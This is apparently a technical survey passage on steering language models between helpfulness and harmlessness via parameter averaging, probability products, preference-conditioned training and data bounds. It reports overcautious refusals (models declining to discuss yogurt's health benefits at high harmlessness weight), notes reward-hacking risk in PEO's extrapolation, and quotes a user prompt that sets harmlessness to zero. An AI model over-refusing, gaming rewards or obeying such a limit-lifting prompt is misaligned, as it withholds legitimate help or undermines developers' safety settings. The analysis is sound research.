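A developer who has trained two policies can create new ones between them without another training run, either by averaging the models' parameters or by running both models and combining their probabilities for each next token. A developer can also train a single model that takes the preference weights as input. With any of these methods, a user with weights (0.6, 0.4) gets a policy made for those weights instead of the nearest one in a fixed portfolio, so the earlier counts of how many policies are needed to cover a front no longer apply.

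### Averaging parameters

Ramé and colleagues introduced rewarded soups in 2023. The developer trains one specialist per objective, all from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters in proportion to the preference weights:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_dθ_d

θᵢ stands for all the parameters of the specialist for objective i. For weights (0.75, 0.25), every parameter is three quarters of its value in the helpfulness specialist plus one quarter of its value in the harmlessness specialist.

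Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network. For example, a network can compute |x| by adding the outputs of two units, one that passes on x when x is positive and one that passes on −x when x is negative. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order also computes |x|, but averaging the two networks gives each unit an input weight of zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

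Soups therefore work only if the models on the straight line between the specialists also perform well. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity, and Gupta and colleagues say that rewarded soups rely on it. Specialists fine-tuned from the same model are more likely to have it, because their units tend to keep the same roles.

A path of low loss isn't enough to cover a front, though. Suppose the specialists are at 0° and 90° on the quarter circle and both scores change at a constant rate along the path between them. The even mixture then scores 0.5 on both objectives. A user who weights the objectives equally gets 0.5 from it, the same as from either specialist and 29.3 per cent less than from the ideal policy. The soup improves on the specialists only if the path bulges outward from the straight line between their scores.

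Even on a good path, the best mixture for a user may not match their preference weights. Suppose each score falls with the square of the distance from its own specialist's parameters. If both scores fall at the same rate, the soup for weights w is the best policy for w. If helpfulness falls four times as fast as harmlessness, the best mixture for a user with equal weights is 80 per cent helpfulness specialist and 20 per cent harmlessness specialist. For this user, an equal mixture is worse than the helpfulness specialist alone.

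### How well soups have worked

The evidence on soups is mixed. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues) compares soups with separate models trained for eleven weightings. The soups had a larger hypervolume on GPT-2, a small language model (0.184 against 0.177), but a smaller one on Alpaca-7B (0.143 against 0.169).

In *PEO*, Liu (2025) trained specialists for helpfulness and harmlessness by direct preference optimization (DPO) and tested a soup, or weight average, of the two on five sets of prompts. When the starting model was Llama-1-7B, at least one specialist beat the soup on both objectives on four of the five sets. On one of those four, AlpacaEval, both specialists beat it on both objectives.

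Gupta and colleagues built soups from specialists trained with an online form of DPO, which uses responses freshly sampled from the model. These soups had the widest front of any method in the study and the highest score on each single objective. Between these extremes, the soups did worse than a single model trained on many weightings. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the specialists' poor scores on the objectives they weren't trained on.

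Bone Soups, a later method, addresses this weakness by training each ingredient on a blend of the rewards, for example with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and then adjusting the mixing proportions to account for the blending. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this raised hypervolume on a helpfulness and harmlessness task from 8.79 to 9.48. But the front collapsed for some blends, including (0.6, 0.4), which the Bone Soups paper had recommended. The two ingredients train on similar rewards at that setting, so they may differ too little to interpolate between.

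### Multiplying probabilities

Averaging probabilities instead of parameters has a firmer theoretical basis, provided the average is geometric. The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty extends to d objectives, with the probability of response y proportional to

π₀(y) · exp([w₁r₁(y) + … + w_d r_d(y)] / β)

The specialist for objective i has all its weight on that objective, so πᵢ(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β). Rearranging, exp(rᵢ(y)/β) is proportional to πᵢ(y)/π₀(y). Substituting this for each reward in the first formula gives

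π_w(y) ∝ π₀(y) · [π₁(y)/π₀(y)]^(w₁) · … · [π_d(y)/π₀(y)]^(w_d)

The weights sum to one, so the reference model cancels:

π_w(y) ∝ π₁(y)^(w₁) · … · π_d(y)^(w_d)

In theory, training one specialist per objective is enough to produce the best policy for every weighting of the objectives.

In the three-response example, the product behaves very differently from a specialist picked at random. At β = 0.1, each specialist gives the cautious answer only 1.8 per cent of the time, so picking one at random gives the same rate. The product at equal weights gives the cautious answer 58 per cent of the time, exactly as a policy trained for those weights would. The rate is higher because the product penalises any response that either specialist nearly rules out, and the helpfulness specialist almost never refuses while the harmlessness specialist almost never answers in full.

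The derivation requires all specialists to share a reference model and a value of β. If the harmlessness specialist were trained with twice the β, harmlessness would have half its intended influence on the product.

It also requires each specialist to be exactly optimal, including on responses it almost never gives. At β = 0.01, the ideal helpfulness specialist gives the cautious answer with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and refuses with probability 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The product favours the cautious answer because the second probability is so much smaller than the first. Training by sampling responses can't learn these probabilities accurately, since neither response would ever be sampled. If the specialist refused once in a trillion times, the mixture at equal weights would almost always refuse.

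### One token at a time

Computing the product over whole responses would mean comparing every possible response. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead applies the rule one token at a time. At each step, it raises each specialist's next-token probabilities to the power wᵢ, multiplies them across specialists, and rescales the results to sum to one. PALM's experiments used MOD on two tasks.

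The rescaling causes an error because it does not account for how much the specialists will disagree at later tokens. Suppose the full answer and the refusal both begin with "I", while the cautious answer begins with "Some". At β = 0.1, both specialists start with "I" 98.2 per cent of the time, one to answer and the other to refuse, so the token-by-token mixture does too. The specialists disagree only at the next token, where the mixture picks answering or refusing with equal probability. It therefore gives the cautious answer 1.8 per cent of the time instead of 58 per cent. If the three responses began with different words, the token-by-token result would be exact.

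Correcting the error would require multiplying each candidate token's probability by a measure of how well the specialists agree on what follows it. Estimating that measure would require looking ahead through many continuations. MOD also runs every specialist for every token, so generating text with four objectives takes about four times as much computation. The specialists must also share a vocabulary.

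### Extrapolating beyond the specialists

The exponents in the product don't have to sum to one. If they sum to c, and the reference model gets the remaining exponent of 1 − c, the result is the best policy for the same weights under a penalty of β/c. Doubling the exponents therefore amounts to halving β. Ren and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their own models and use it to move a whole front closer to or further from the starting model after training.

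Liu does something similar with parameters. Let Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ be the change that training made to specialist i, where θ₀ is the starting model. PEO first forms a soup and then adds more of each change:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + φ₁Δ₁ + φ₂Δ₂

When the λs sum to one, this is the starting model plus (λ₁ + φ₁) times the first change and (λ₂ + φ₂) times the second. With all four coefficients at 0.5, the model gets both changes at full strength, while an even soup gets half of each. PEO finds the coefficients by searching on a set of development prompts, without further training.

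The next table shows results on test prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The first number in each cell is the helpfulness score, and the second is a harm score, for which lower is better.

| Starting model | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Soup | PEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 6.31 / −7.86 | 3.93 / −12.43 | 4.11 / −9.55 | 13.59 / −12.67 |
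| Llama-3-8B | 5.74 / −7.57 | 3.10 / −10.66 | 4.22 / −8.70 | 14.58 / −11.44 |
| Gemma-2B | 8.16 / −6.44 | 7.81 / −7.18 | 7.99 / −6.50 | 13.06 / −11.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.58 / −6.75 | 7.73 / −9.83 | 8.19 / −7.92 | 10.34 / −11.45 |

PEO beats both specialists on both scores for all four models. On the other test sets, it keeps only its lead on helpfulness. On the Vicuna prompts, for instance, at least one specialist had a lower cost than PEO for three of the four starting models. On the conversations in the table, three versions of Llama-1-7B trained by reinforcement learning had lower costs than PEO, from −13.29 to −15.03, but none scored above 2.12 on helpfulness.

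Gains this large suggest that the specialists could have scored much higher on the reward models. If extrapolation works like a smaller β, PEO's front lies further out partly because its policies have moved further from the starting model. Specialists trained longer or with a weaker penalty might have closed some of the gap, but Liu doesn't report that comparison. Moving further also increases the risk of reward hacking, which these scores may not reveal because Liu used the same reward and cost models to guide the search and score the results.

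Liu's theoretical argument treats each change as a small step in the direction that improves its objective. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance moved, so the argument is weakest where PEO extrapolates furthest.

In one sample exchange, a user asks for a company founder's home address. The harmlessness specialist refuses. The helpfulness specialist gives an address in New York and claims that the founder probably lives at the company's headquarters. PEO's model declines to give the home address but gives the headquarters address, also in New York. Liu presents this as both helpful and harmless, but the published answers hide the street numbers, so readers can't tell whether it is the same address the helpfulness specialist gave.

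### One model that reads the weights

A preference-conditioned policy learns its intermediate behaviour during training instead of assembling it afterwards. Ren and colleagues train one with a weighted sum of DPO losses. At each training step they draw new weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random non-negative numbers that sum to one. Small networks turn the weights into a mask that rescales eight trainable vectors placed in front of the prompt. The language model processes these vectors as if they were extra words.

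They trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and evaluated eleven weightings. On GPT-2, the conditioned model's hypervolume was 0.194, higher than that of the soups or the separately trained models. On Alpaca-7B, it nearly matched the separate models (0.1689 against 0.1687) but took 2.4 hours to train instead of 26. In a search-ranking task with five objectives, its hypervolume was 24 per cent larger than that of separate training. However, eleven weightings are very few for five objectives, since a grid in steps of one tenth would have 1,001.

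For the language models, these hypervolumes measure how well a model predicts which of two existing responses annotators preferred. A model can improve at this without writing better responses, so the scores are weaker evidence of coverage than rewards on newly generated text.

Gupta and colleagues' method, MO-ODPO, trains a model on its own responses. It draws random weights for each prompt and writes them into the prompt as text, such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The model samples two responses, reward models score both on every objective, and the response with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred one in a DPO update.

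Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on dialogue and summarisation, using two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. They compared it with rewarded soups, soups of online-DPO specialists, RiC, and a conditioned model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. MO-ODPO's front dominated all the others except the online-DPO soups' front, which extended further at the ends. They plot the fronts but don't report hypervolumes. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra, another Google model, judged responses at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 per cent higher than the baselines'. The lead was smallest over the conditioned model trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that much of the benefit came from conditioning.

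### When the model ignores the weights

A conditioned model can behave similarly under very different weights. In Gupta and colleagues' dialogue task, training mostly on extreme weights produced a model that could be either helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. In their summarisation task, a model trained mostly on nearly equal weights behaved almost the same at every setting. They found by trial and error that the best training distribution of weights was uniform for dialogue and tilted towards the extremes for summarisation.

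The method's labels help explain why a model can get stuck. In the three-response example, a model that nearly always gives the cautious answer will usually sample two cautious answers. Neither is better under any weights, so these pairs don't train the model to respond to the weights. Lee and colleagues saw a similar problem when they reimplemented MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA adapters. After four rounds of training, its front was still bunched together. They attribute the failure to their smaller training setup, since the original experiments did produce a spread-out front.

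A conditioned model's responses can also vary little because of the objectives chosen. When Lee and colleagues paired a general quality score with faithfulness in summarisation, their conditioned model gave nearly identical responses at every setting. Models trained separately for each weighting hardly differed either, so there was little of a Pareto front to cover.

### Choosing the training weights adversarially

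The best distribution of objective weights for training varies by task, so Lee and colleagues let it change during training. Their method, MAESTRO, adds an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each prompt and trains the model by reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. An adversary controls the Dirichlet distribution that supplies the weights and shifts it towards weights where the model currently scores badly.

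Training starts with all weights equally likely. In each round, the model answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. The adversary ranks the answers on each objective and takes a weighted sum of the ranks, so that an objective with larger raw scores doesn't dominate. It then adjusts the distribution to make low-scoring weights more common, and the model trains on 64 new prompts with weights from the adjusted distribution.

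Training on a fixed distribution can sacrifice performance on a minority of weightings. If a change to the model improves the weighted score by 0.1 for 90 per cent of the training weightings and lowers it by 0.1 for the rest, the average rises by 0.08 and training will favour the change. The adversary reduces this average gain by sampling the weightings with lowered scores more often.

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with four other methods on LLaMA-2-7B, using the BeaverTails dataset and eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. One baseline, Panacea, samples the weights from a fixed distribution and feeds them into every layer's adapter. The table shows averages over five runs. The weighted scores count only the response generated for the weights the user requested, so a model that follows those weights poorly also scores lower.

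| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score | Highest weighted score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 | at least 18.8 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.19 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.56 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | **10.59** | **1.32** | **0.76** | 1.92 | **9.0** |

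MAESTRO leads on hypervolume and on the average and lowest scores, and it trains in less than half the time of any baseline. But both kinds of soup and RiC beat it on the highest weighted score, here and on a second task that trades humour against helpfulness. The user with the highest score is presumably near one end of the range of preferences, where a rewarded soup is simply a model trained for one objective. Someone who cares almost only about helpfulness may therefore still be better off with a model trained only for that.

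A stronger effective KL penalty may limit the conditioned model's performance at the ends. For any behaviour the model shares across all weightings, each of two objectives counts at half weight on average, while the KL penalty applies in full. Lee and colleagues got better fronts when they halved β, but they also allowed those runs to move further from the reference model, so the smaller β may not explain all of the improvement.

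On summarisation, where the objectives barely conflict, MAESTRO's lead nearly vanished. Its hypervolume was 1.478 against 1.470 for Bone Soups, a difference well within the variation between runs, and its average weighted score ranked third.

The ablation on a different dialogue dataset gives better evidence for the adversary. Of three fixed distributions, the one concentrated near equal weights was the best when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst when they were humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs of objectives.

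However, the adversary selects weights with a low score, whether or not a better score is achievable, so it doesn't measure the approximation gap. On the quarter circle, even a perfect model scores only 0.707 at equal weights, compared with 1 when all the weight is on one objective. The adversary would therefore keep directing training towards the middle even when the score there couldn't improve. Lee and colleagues plot MAESTRO against separately trained policies, which it matches or exceeds, but they don't calculate a gap from the comparison. Wherever MAESTRO scores higher, the separate policies can't have been optimal.

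### A single policy for uneven and straight fronts

Sampling more weights doesn't help where the best policy for a weighted sum jumps from one corner of the front to another. Kubo and colleagues therefore train their conditioned policy on a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarization:

u = −τ · log Σₖ exp(wₖ · (Iₖ − Rₖ) / τ)

Here Iₖ is an upper bound on the score for objective k, and a smaller τ brings the formula closer to the largest weighted shortfall. For problems with finitely many states and actions, there is a proof that each set of positive weights picks out exactly one point on the front, and that every point on the front is picked out by some weights. If no weight falls below a fixed minimum, a small change in the weights changes the scores only slightly.

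In each round, their algorithm calculates how much each objective currently affects u, uses those amounts as temporary weights, and improves the policy on the weighted reward while penalising distance from the previous round's policy. Because the penalty is relative to the previous policy rather than a fixed one, it doesn't pull the final result away from the front, unlike CAPQL's entropy bonus. In a test with four states, two actions and 100 weightings, ordinary weighted sums found only the corners. CAPQL found points between them but missed the true front, while the new algorithm covered the front fairly evenly.

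On the eight standard tasks, the full method had the best average hypervolume rank, at 1.75, followed by a simpler version of the same method. The best outside method, PreCo, averaged 3.75. The full method's lead over PreCo was much smaller on expected utility, where their average ranks were 3.12 and 3.38, with overlapping error ranges. This fits the theory, because points between the corners of a straight front add hypervolume but don't increase expected utility for users whose preferences are weighted sums.

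For simulated robots, Kubo and colleagues used only the simpler version, because the full update is hard to run stably on those tasks. Among methods that learn directly from experience, it tied with an existing method, COLA, for the best hypervolume rank. Among methods that also learn a model of the environment, its average rank was 1.25, ahead of CAPQL at 1.75. Average ranks don't show how large the differences in coverage were, and none of these tasks involved a language model.

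### Continuous control or a short menu

With two objectives, continuous control improves little on a good portfolio. Five well-placed policies on the quarter circle have a worst loss of 1.2 per cent, so a perfect conditioned model could improve on them by at most that much, and an imperfect one could easily do worse. The case for continuous control is stronger when there are many objectives, because a portfolio would then need dozens or thousands of policies for the same accuracy, or when users' weights change from one request to the next.

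Every setting is also a separate behaviour to test. If users can set weights in steps of 1 per cent, two objectives give 101 settings and four give 176,851. Testing a sample of them is reasonable if behaviour changes gradually with the weights, but Kubo and colleagues prove gradual change only for average scores in small, exactly solved problems. With a weak KL penalty, behaviour can still change abruptly, as in the three-response example.

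Some published examples show what testers might find. Gupta and colleagues gave the conditioned baseline and MO-ODPO's model a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and a question about using a fake identity to get a job at a bank. The baseline suggested creating a fake CV, while MO-ODPO's model warned against the plan. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weights guide a model's behaviour but don't guarantee it.

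Problems can also occur at the cautious end. When Lee and colleagues set the harmlessness weight high on one dataset, their models refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training had scored such refusals highly, and the problem became apparent only with a second reward model. Every method they compared had this problem.

A conditioned model may also respond to instructions it wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues instructed a model trained to balance harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humour and helpfulness instead. It covered most of a front, with four to five times the range of the starting model given the same instructions. This helps developers who want to add an objective without further training, but it also means that testing has to go beyond the settings used in training.

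A developer can limit testing by offering only a few settings of a conditioned model as presets. But when the weights are ordinary text in the prompt, the developer must also keep users from reaching an untested setting by typing "Be 100% helpful, 0% harmless".

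## How limited data restricts coverage

A developer needs data to train the policies in a portfolio, to measure their scores, and to find out which policy suits each user. Extra data for one of these purposes doesn't make up for a shortage in another. For example, a developer with a million training prompts still doesn't know what a new user prefers.

### When policies can share training data

If two policies behave alike, experience that helps to train one also helps to train the other. Zhang and colleagues express this overlap with their conflict coefficient, Γ. For a single prompt, let πₖ be the response distribution of basis policy k, and let π̄ be the average of all K distributions. Then

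Γ = max over k of [Σ_y πₖ(y)² / π̄(y)] − 1

For tasks with several steps, the sum runs over situations and actions, and Γ is the largest value at any step.

In the three-response example, three policies are trained at helpfulness weights of 0, 1/2 and 1. At β = 0.01, each policy almost always gives the same response: one refuses, one answers cautiously and one answers in full. Their responses barely overlap, so Γ is 2, the maximum for three policies. At β = 0.1, their responses overlap more and Γ falls to 1.42.

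A developer can draw B responses from the three policies in equal shares, then reweight them to estimate one policy's average score. The guaranteed mean squared error is 1 + Γ times what B responses from that policy alone would give. At β = 0.01, 3,000 pooled responses therefore give the same guaranteed error as 1,000 from that policy alone, and at β = 0.1 they give the same as about 1,240.

Zhang and colleagues use Γ to bound what a learner loses while it is still learning. In each of T episodes, the learner receives a user's preference weights, chooses a policy and observes the result. Its regret is the total shortfall, over all episodes, between the best achievable weighted reward and the weighted reward of the policy it chose. Leaving out an initial phase, the regret is with probability 1 − δ at most a constant times

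H · √(C · (1 + Γ) · ln(K|F|T/δ) · T)

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and |F| is the number of candidate value functions (estimates of future reward) that the learner considers for each basis policy. The coverability coefficient C is large when no single way of exploring can reach everything the possible policies reach.

Regret per episode falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. If the basis policies have nothing in common, 1 + Γ equals K, and the learner needs roughly K times as many episodes as it would if they were identical. Zhang and colleagues also show that this increase can't be avoided in general. They construct problems with K separate branches, one for each objective. Each branch contains a choice between two actions, and observations in one branch don't reveal the better action in another.

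The upper bound requires strong assumptions. Every policy the learner tries, not only the optimal ones, must be an exact mixture of the basis policies. Each basis policy must keep appearing often enough in the learner's experience, and the candidate value functions must include the correct ones. The learner must also find the most optimistic candidate among all those that fit the data, which is impractical with a large neural network.

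For language models, C can make the bound far too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy that is optimal under a KL penalty can make a response up to e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does. This limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. C comes close to it if the learner has to allow for any rewards in that range and every individual response is very unlikely, as long responses usually are.

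Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't directly apply to the routed ensembles they trained. In the proof, the learner checks each candidate against the whole history of episodes, but routing trains each member only on the trajectories assigned to it.

### The loss that more data can't remove

When K policies are too few to be optimal for everyone, the regret splits exactly into two sums over the episodes:

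regret = Σ [best achievable − best of the K policies] + Σ [best of the K policies − policy used]

The first sum depends only on the portfolio and users' weights. It grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so its loss per episode stays constant. The second sum, the learning error, grows roughly with √T, so its loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Zhang and colleagues bound the first part by Hε per episode, where ε is the distance between the optimal behaviour and the nearest mixture of basis policies. With rewards of at most 1 per step, H is also the largest possible total reward. For the hopper residuals given earlier, the bound allows an average loss of 23 per cent of the largest possible reward even with 15 selected policies, and it gives no guarantee for the three policies that routing learned.

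With a fixed amount of data, adding policies reduces the first part of the loss but can increase the second. The quarter circle gives an illustration. K well-placed policies leave a gap of about 0.31/K². Assume that the developer divides N training samples equally among them, and that a policy trained on n samples falls short by 1/√n. The learning error is then √(K/N). This formula is only a convenient assumption with the usual square-root form, not a measured learning curve. For N = 10,000 it gives these losses:

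| Policies | Gap from having only K | Learning error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.014 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| 7 | 0.006 | 0.026 | **0.033** |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Training seven policies works best, though any number from five to ten works almost as well. The best number is three with 100 samples and 17 with a million. It grows only as the fifth root of the number of samples, so a developer with a hundred times as much data should train about two and a half times as many policies.

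On a straight front, two policies leave no gap, and adding a third would only leave less data for each. On a curved front, neighbouring policies behave alike and can share data, so 1 + Γ can stay well below K. A larger portfolio then adds less learning error than assumed in the table.

### Collecting data before the weights are known

Developers usually collect training data before they know what weights users will want. In *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, Wang (2026) works out how much data is enough to serve every possible weighting. The task has S situations and A actions. The learner knows all m reward functions but not which situations follow from which actions. It can query a simulator, which samples the next situation for any situation and action. After the last query, it must be able to produce a policy within ε of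 the best for any weights and any starting situation.

Wang proves that the number of queries required in the worst case grows as

(S · A · H³ / ε²) · min{S, 1 + ln m}

apart from logarithmic factors in S, A, H and 1/ε. Here H is the effective number of steps over which rewards count. Without the last factor, this is the known rate for a single reward.

The last factor is about 1.7 for two objectives and 3.3 for ten, if there are at least four situations. Going from two to ten objectives only about doubles the data, while a grid of weights in steps of one tenth becomes more than 8,000 times larger. So one dataset can support far more policies than a developer could realistically train. Wang's learner computes each policy on request instead of storing a portfolio. The theorem doesn't count that computation, which for a language model could mean another training run for each request.

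The logarithm comes from approximating a weighted sum of reward functions by the average of k of them, drawn at random with probabilities equal to the preference weights. For 1,000 combinations of situation and action, some average of 415 draws comes within 0.1 of the correct weighted reward for every combination, regardless of the number of objectives. With m objectives, there are at most mᵏ such averages, and the data needed to estimate all of them accurately at once grows with the logarithm of that number, k · ln m. Fine approximations need a large k, so using them alone would multiply the data requirement. Wang avoids this by starting from a coarse approximation and adding successively smaller corrections, which vary less and are easier to estimate.

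A different example shows why the data requirement can't grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of objectives. In it, an action has d possible outcomes with unknown probabilities, and each of the 2^d subsets of outcomes has an objective that rewards exactly the outcomes in that subset. To serve all of these objectives, a learner must know the d probabilities, which takes data in proportion to d, the base-2 logarithm of 2^d.

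Earlier bounds grew faster or covered other conditions. In 2021, Wu, Braverman and Yang gave a bound for learning without known weights that grows with m or S, whichever is smaller. Jin and colleagues had required the data to support any reward function specified later, so their bound grows with S² instead of S. Qiu and colleagues also collect data first and accept any number of weightings afterwards, but they use Chebyshev scalarization. The reward functions aren't given in advance, so their algorithm explores where its estimates of the rewards or the next situations are uncertain. Their data requirement also grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data.

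Wang's result applies poorly to language models. When a model adds a token, the next situation is the text so far plus that token, so the developer already knows what Wang's learner has to discover. The developer lacks accurate reward functions, which Wang takes as given. Wang uses the same three responses and scores as the running example to show that specialists are not enough for every user, but that problem has only one situation and known rewards, so it would require no queries.

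There are also far too many situations for Wang's method, which samples every combination of situation and action equally often. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion texts of just two tokens. The sufficient sample size contains a constant of about a million, and the matching lower bound applies only to errors below 1/4,096 of the largest possible score. The theorem is useful for understanding how the data requirement grows, but a developer couldn't use it to decide how much data to collect.

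### How many prompts a measurement takes

After training the policies, the developer has to estimate their average scores. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that an average over n random prompts is off by more than t is at most 2 · exp(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Five policies and two objectives give ten averages. All ten are within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence if the sum of their bounds, 20 · exp(−2n · 0.02²), is at most 0.05, which takes about 7,500 prompts per policy. The policies can all answer the same prompts, so the total is about 7,500 prompts and 37,500 responses.

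These measurements cover every set of weights. The weights sum to one, so if no average is off by more than 0.02, no weighted sum is either. Adding policies increases the number of responses needed but barely changes the number of prompts. Fifty policies would need about 10,400 prompts and 520,000 responses.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a normal approximation gives about 800 prompts instead of 7,500. But an error of 0.02 is larger than the 1.2 per cent gap that five well-placed policies leave on the quarter circle. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes 16 times as many prompts, about 120,000 by Hoeffding's inequality or 12,600 by the normal approximation.

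A developer can estimate the difference between two policies with fewer prompts by giving both policies the same ones. If the policies' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, this takes a fifth as many prompts as giving each policy different ones. Sampling several answers to each prompt helps less. If half the variance in scores comes from the prompts and half from the sampling of answers, the 100 prompts answered four times each in PALM's HelpSteer test give an estimate only as accurate as 160 prompts answered once.

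Mukherjee and colleagues evaluated HaM on 200 prompts. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at 0.12 for the overall averages of five policies on two objectives, again with rewards between 0 and 1. The plotted points are less certain because each is an average over one cluster of prompts. With ten equal clusters, each point would rest on 20 prompts, and the bound for all 50 points would be 0.46. Even if the standard deviation were 0.2, each score would have a standard error of 0.045.

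### Hypervolume from small batches

HaM also has to estimate scores during training, because computing them on the full dataset at every step would take too long. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. For d objectives, K policies and a random batch of B examples, the estimated hypervolume differs from the full-dataset value, with probability 1 − δ, by at most

dK · √(ln(dK/δ) / (2B))

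With two objectives, five policies and 95 per cent confidence, guaranteeing a hypervolume error of at most 0.1 requires about 26,500 examples. The proof omits a factor of 2 for errors in both directions, and restoring it raises the number to about 30,000. The experiments used a batch size of 8, for which the bound on the error is 5.75. Hypervolume can't exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound guarantees nothing for batches of that size.

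An error of 0.1 may also be large compared with the improvements that training produces. The theorem rescales log-likelihoods using a constant z, which must be at least the negative log-probability of every response in the dataset. If a policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of one half, z must be at least 139. Raising a reward-weighted log-likelihood by 1 then changes the rescaled score by only 0.007.

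Many random errors from inaccurate batches cancel out over thousands of training steps, but some remain because hypervolume is not a simple average. Two policies that both score (0.5, 0.5) on the full dataset have a hypervolume of 0.25. If one batch scores them (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), their estimated hypervolume is 0.32. If the next batch swaps their scores, the estimate is again 0.32. Noise can therefore make policies look more diverse than they are, and averaging over more batches of the same size doesn't correct this error.

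### Errors in the reward models

More prompts bring a measured average closer to the one the reward model would give over all possible prompts, but if the reward model is wrong, that average is wrong too. In the three-response example, a harmlessness model might score the cautious answer at 0.4 instead of 0.6. The cautious answer's weighted score would then be 0.4 + 0.2w, which never exceeds the score of the better of the other two responses and equals it only at equal weights. The developer would conclude that a policy that refuses and one that answers in full together serve every user perfectly, but a user with equal weights would lose 16.7 per cent.

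Mukherjee and colleagues took ready-made reward models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and used them both to weight the training data and to score the results. An error in one of these models would misdirect training and then inflate the scores of the result. A second reward model can expose such errors if it doesn't share them, as in Lee and colleagues' yogurt example.

A developer can also have people score a random sample of responses and compare their scores with the reward model's. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, estimating the average error to within 0.02 for all five policies and both objectives takes about 1,800 judgements for each policy and objective pair, or 18,000 in total. People also make errors when scoring, and the comparison would not reveal a bias that annotators share with the reward model.

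### Matching users to policies

Each user usually provides little data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user on average. Because people's preferences differ, one user's votes may not help predict another's.

If users never make mistakes, a few comparisons are enough to find the best policy for them in a small portfolio. With two objectives, the policies lie in order along the front, and a user's choice between two neighbouring policies shows which side of a dividing line their weights fall on. Five policies have four dividing lines, so a user needs at most three comparisons. Finding the exact weights takes more, because each answer can at best halve the possibilities. With weights in steps of 1 per cent, two objectives require at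 least seven comparisons and four objectives at least 18.

Actual choices are less consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons needed depends on how reliably users notice a difference in reward. Suppose a user with weights (0.75, 0.25) chooses the better answer 73 per cent of the time when the weighted rewards differ by 0.1. For this user, the policy at 22.5° is better than the one at 67.5° by 0.271, so they would prefer it in 94 per cent of comparisons, and the majority of three votes would be right 99 per cent of the time. A user one tenth as sensitive would prefer it in only 57 per cent of comparisons, and would need about 150 of them for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time.

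Adding policies makes it harder to choose the right one. Among five well-placed policies, a user whose ideal policy is the one at 27° loses 4.9 per cent by choosing its neighbour at 45°. The two differ by only 0.036 in weighted reward for this user, so even someone with the higher sensitivity would prefer the right one in 59 per cent of comparisons, and would need about 80 comparisons to identify it with 95 per cent confidence. A user who made three comparisons and picked the policy preferred in most of them would choose wrongly 37 per cent of the time. Averaged over right and wrong choices, the loss would be 1.8 per cent, which is more than the 1.2 per cent maximum for users who always choose correctly.

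These figures apply when each vote compares the policies' average scores, but users see individual answers. Two policies that differ on risky requests may give the same answer to a cooking question. If their answers differ on only one prompt in twenty, it takes about 60 random prompts to get three informative comparisons. The developer can save users most of that effort by choosing prompts on which the answers differ.

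*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) matches users to individual responses instead of policies. For each question, its method, USERALIGN, builds a pool of 20 candidate responses for text tasks or 40 for image tasks. The user compares two candidates at a time, and the preferred one is then compared with a new candidate. The paper reports high win rates with few queries, even when the candidates come from a general model prompted only with the question. If answers about one pair revealed nothing about the others, finding the best of 20 candidates would take 19 error-free comparisons, so a method that needs fewer must use some pattern in the user's preferences. Unlike a chosen response, a chosen policy can be reused for later questions.

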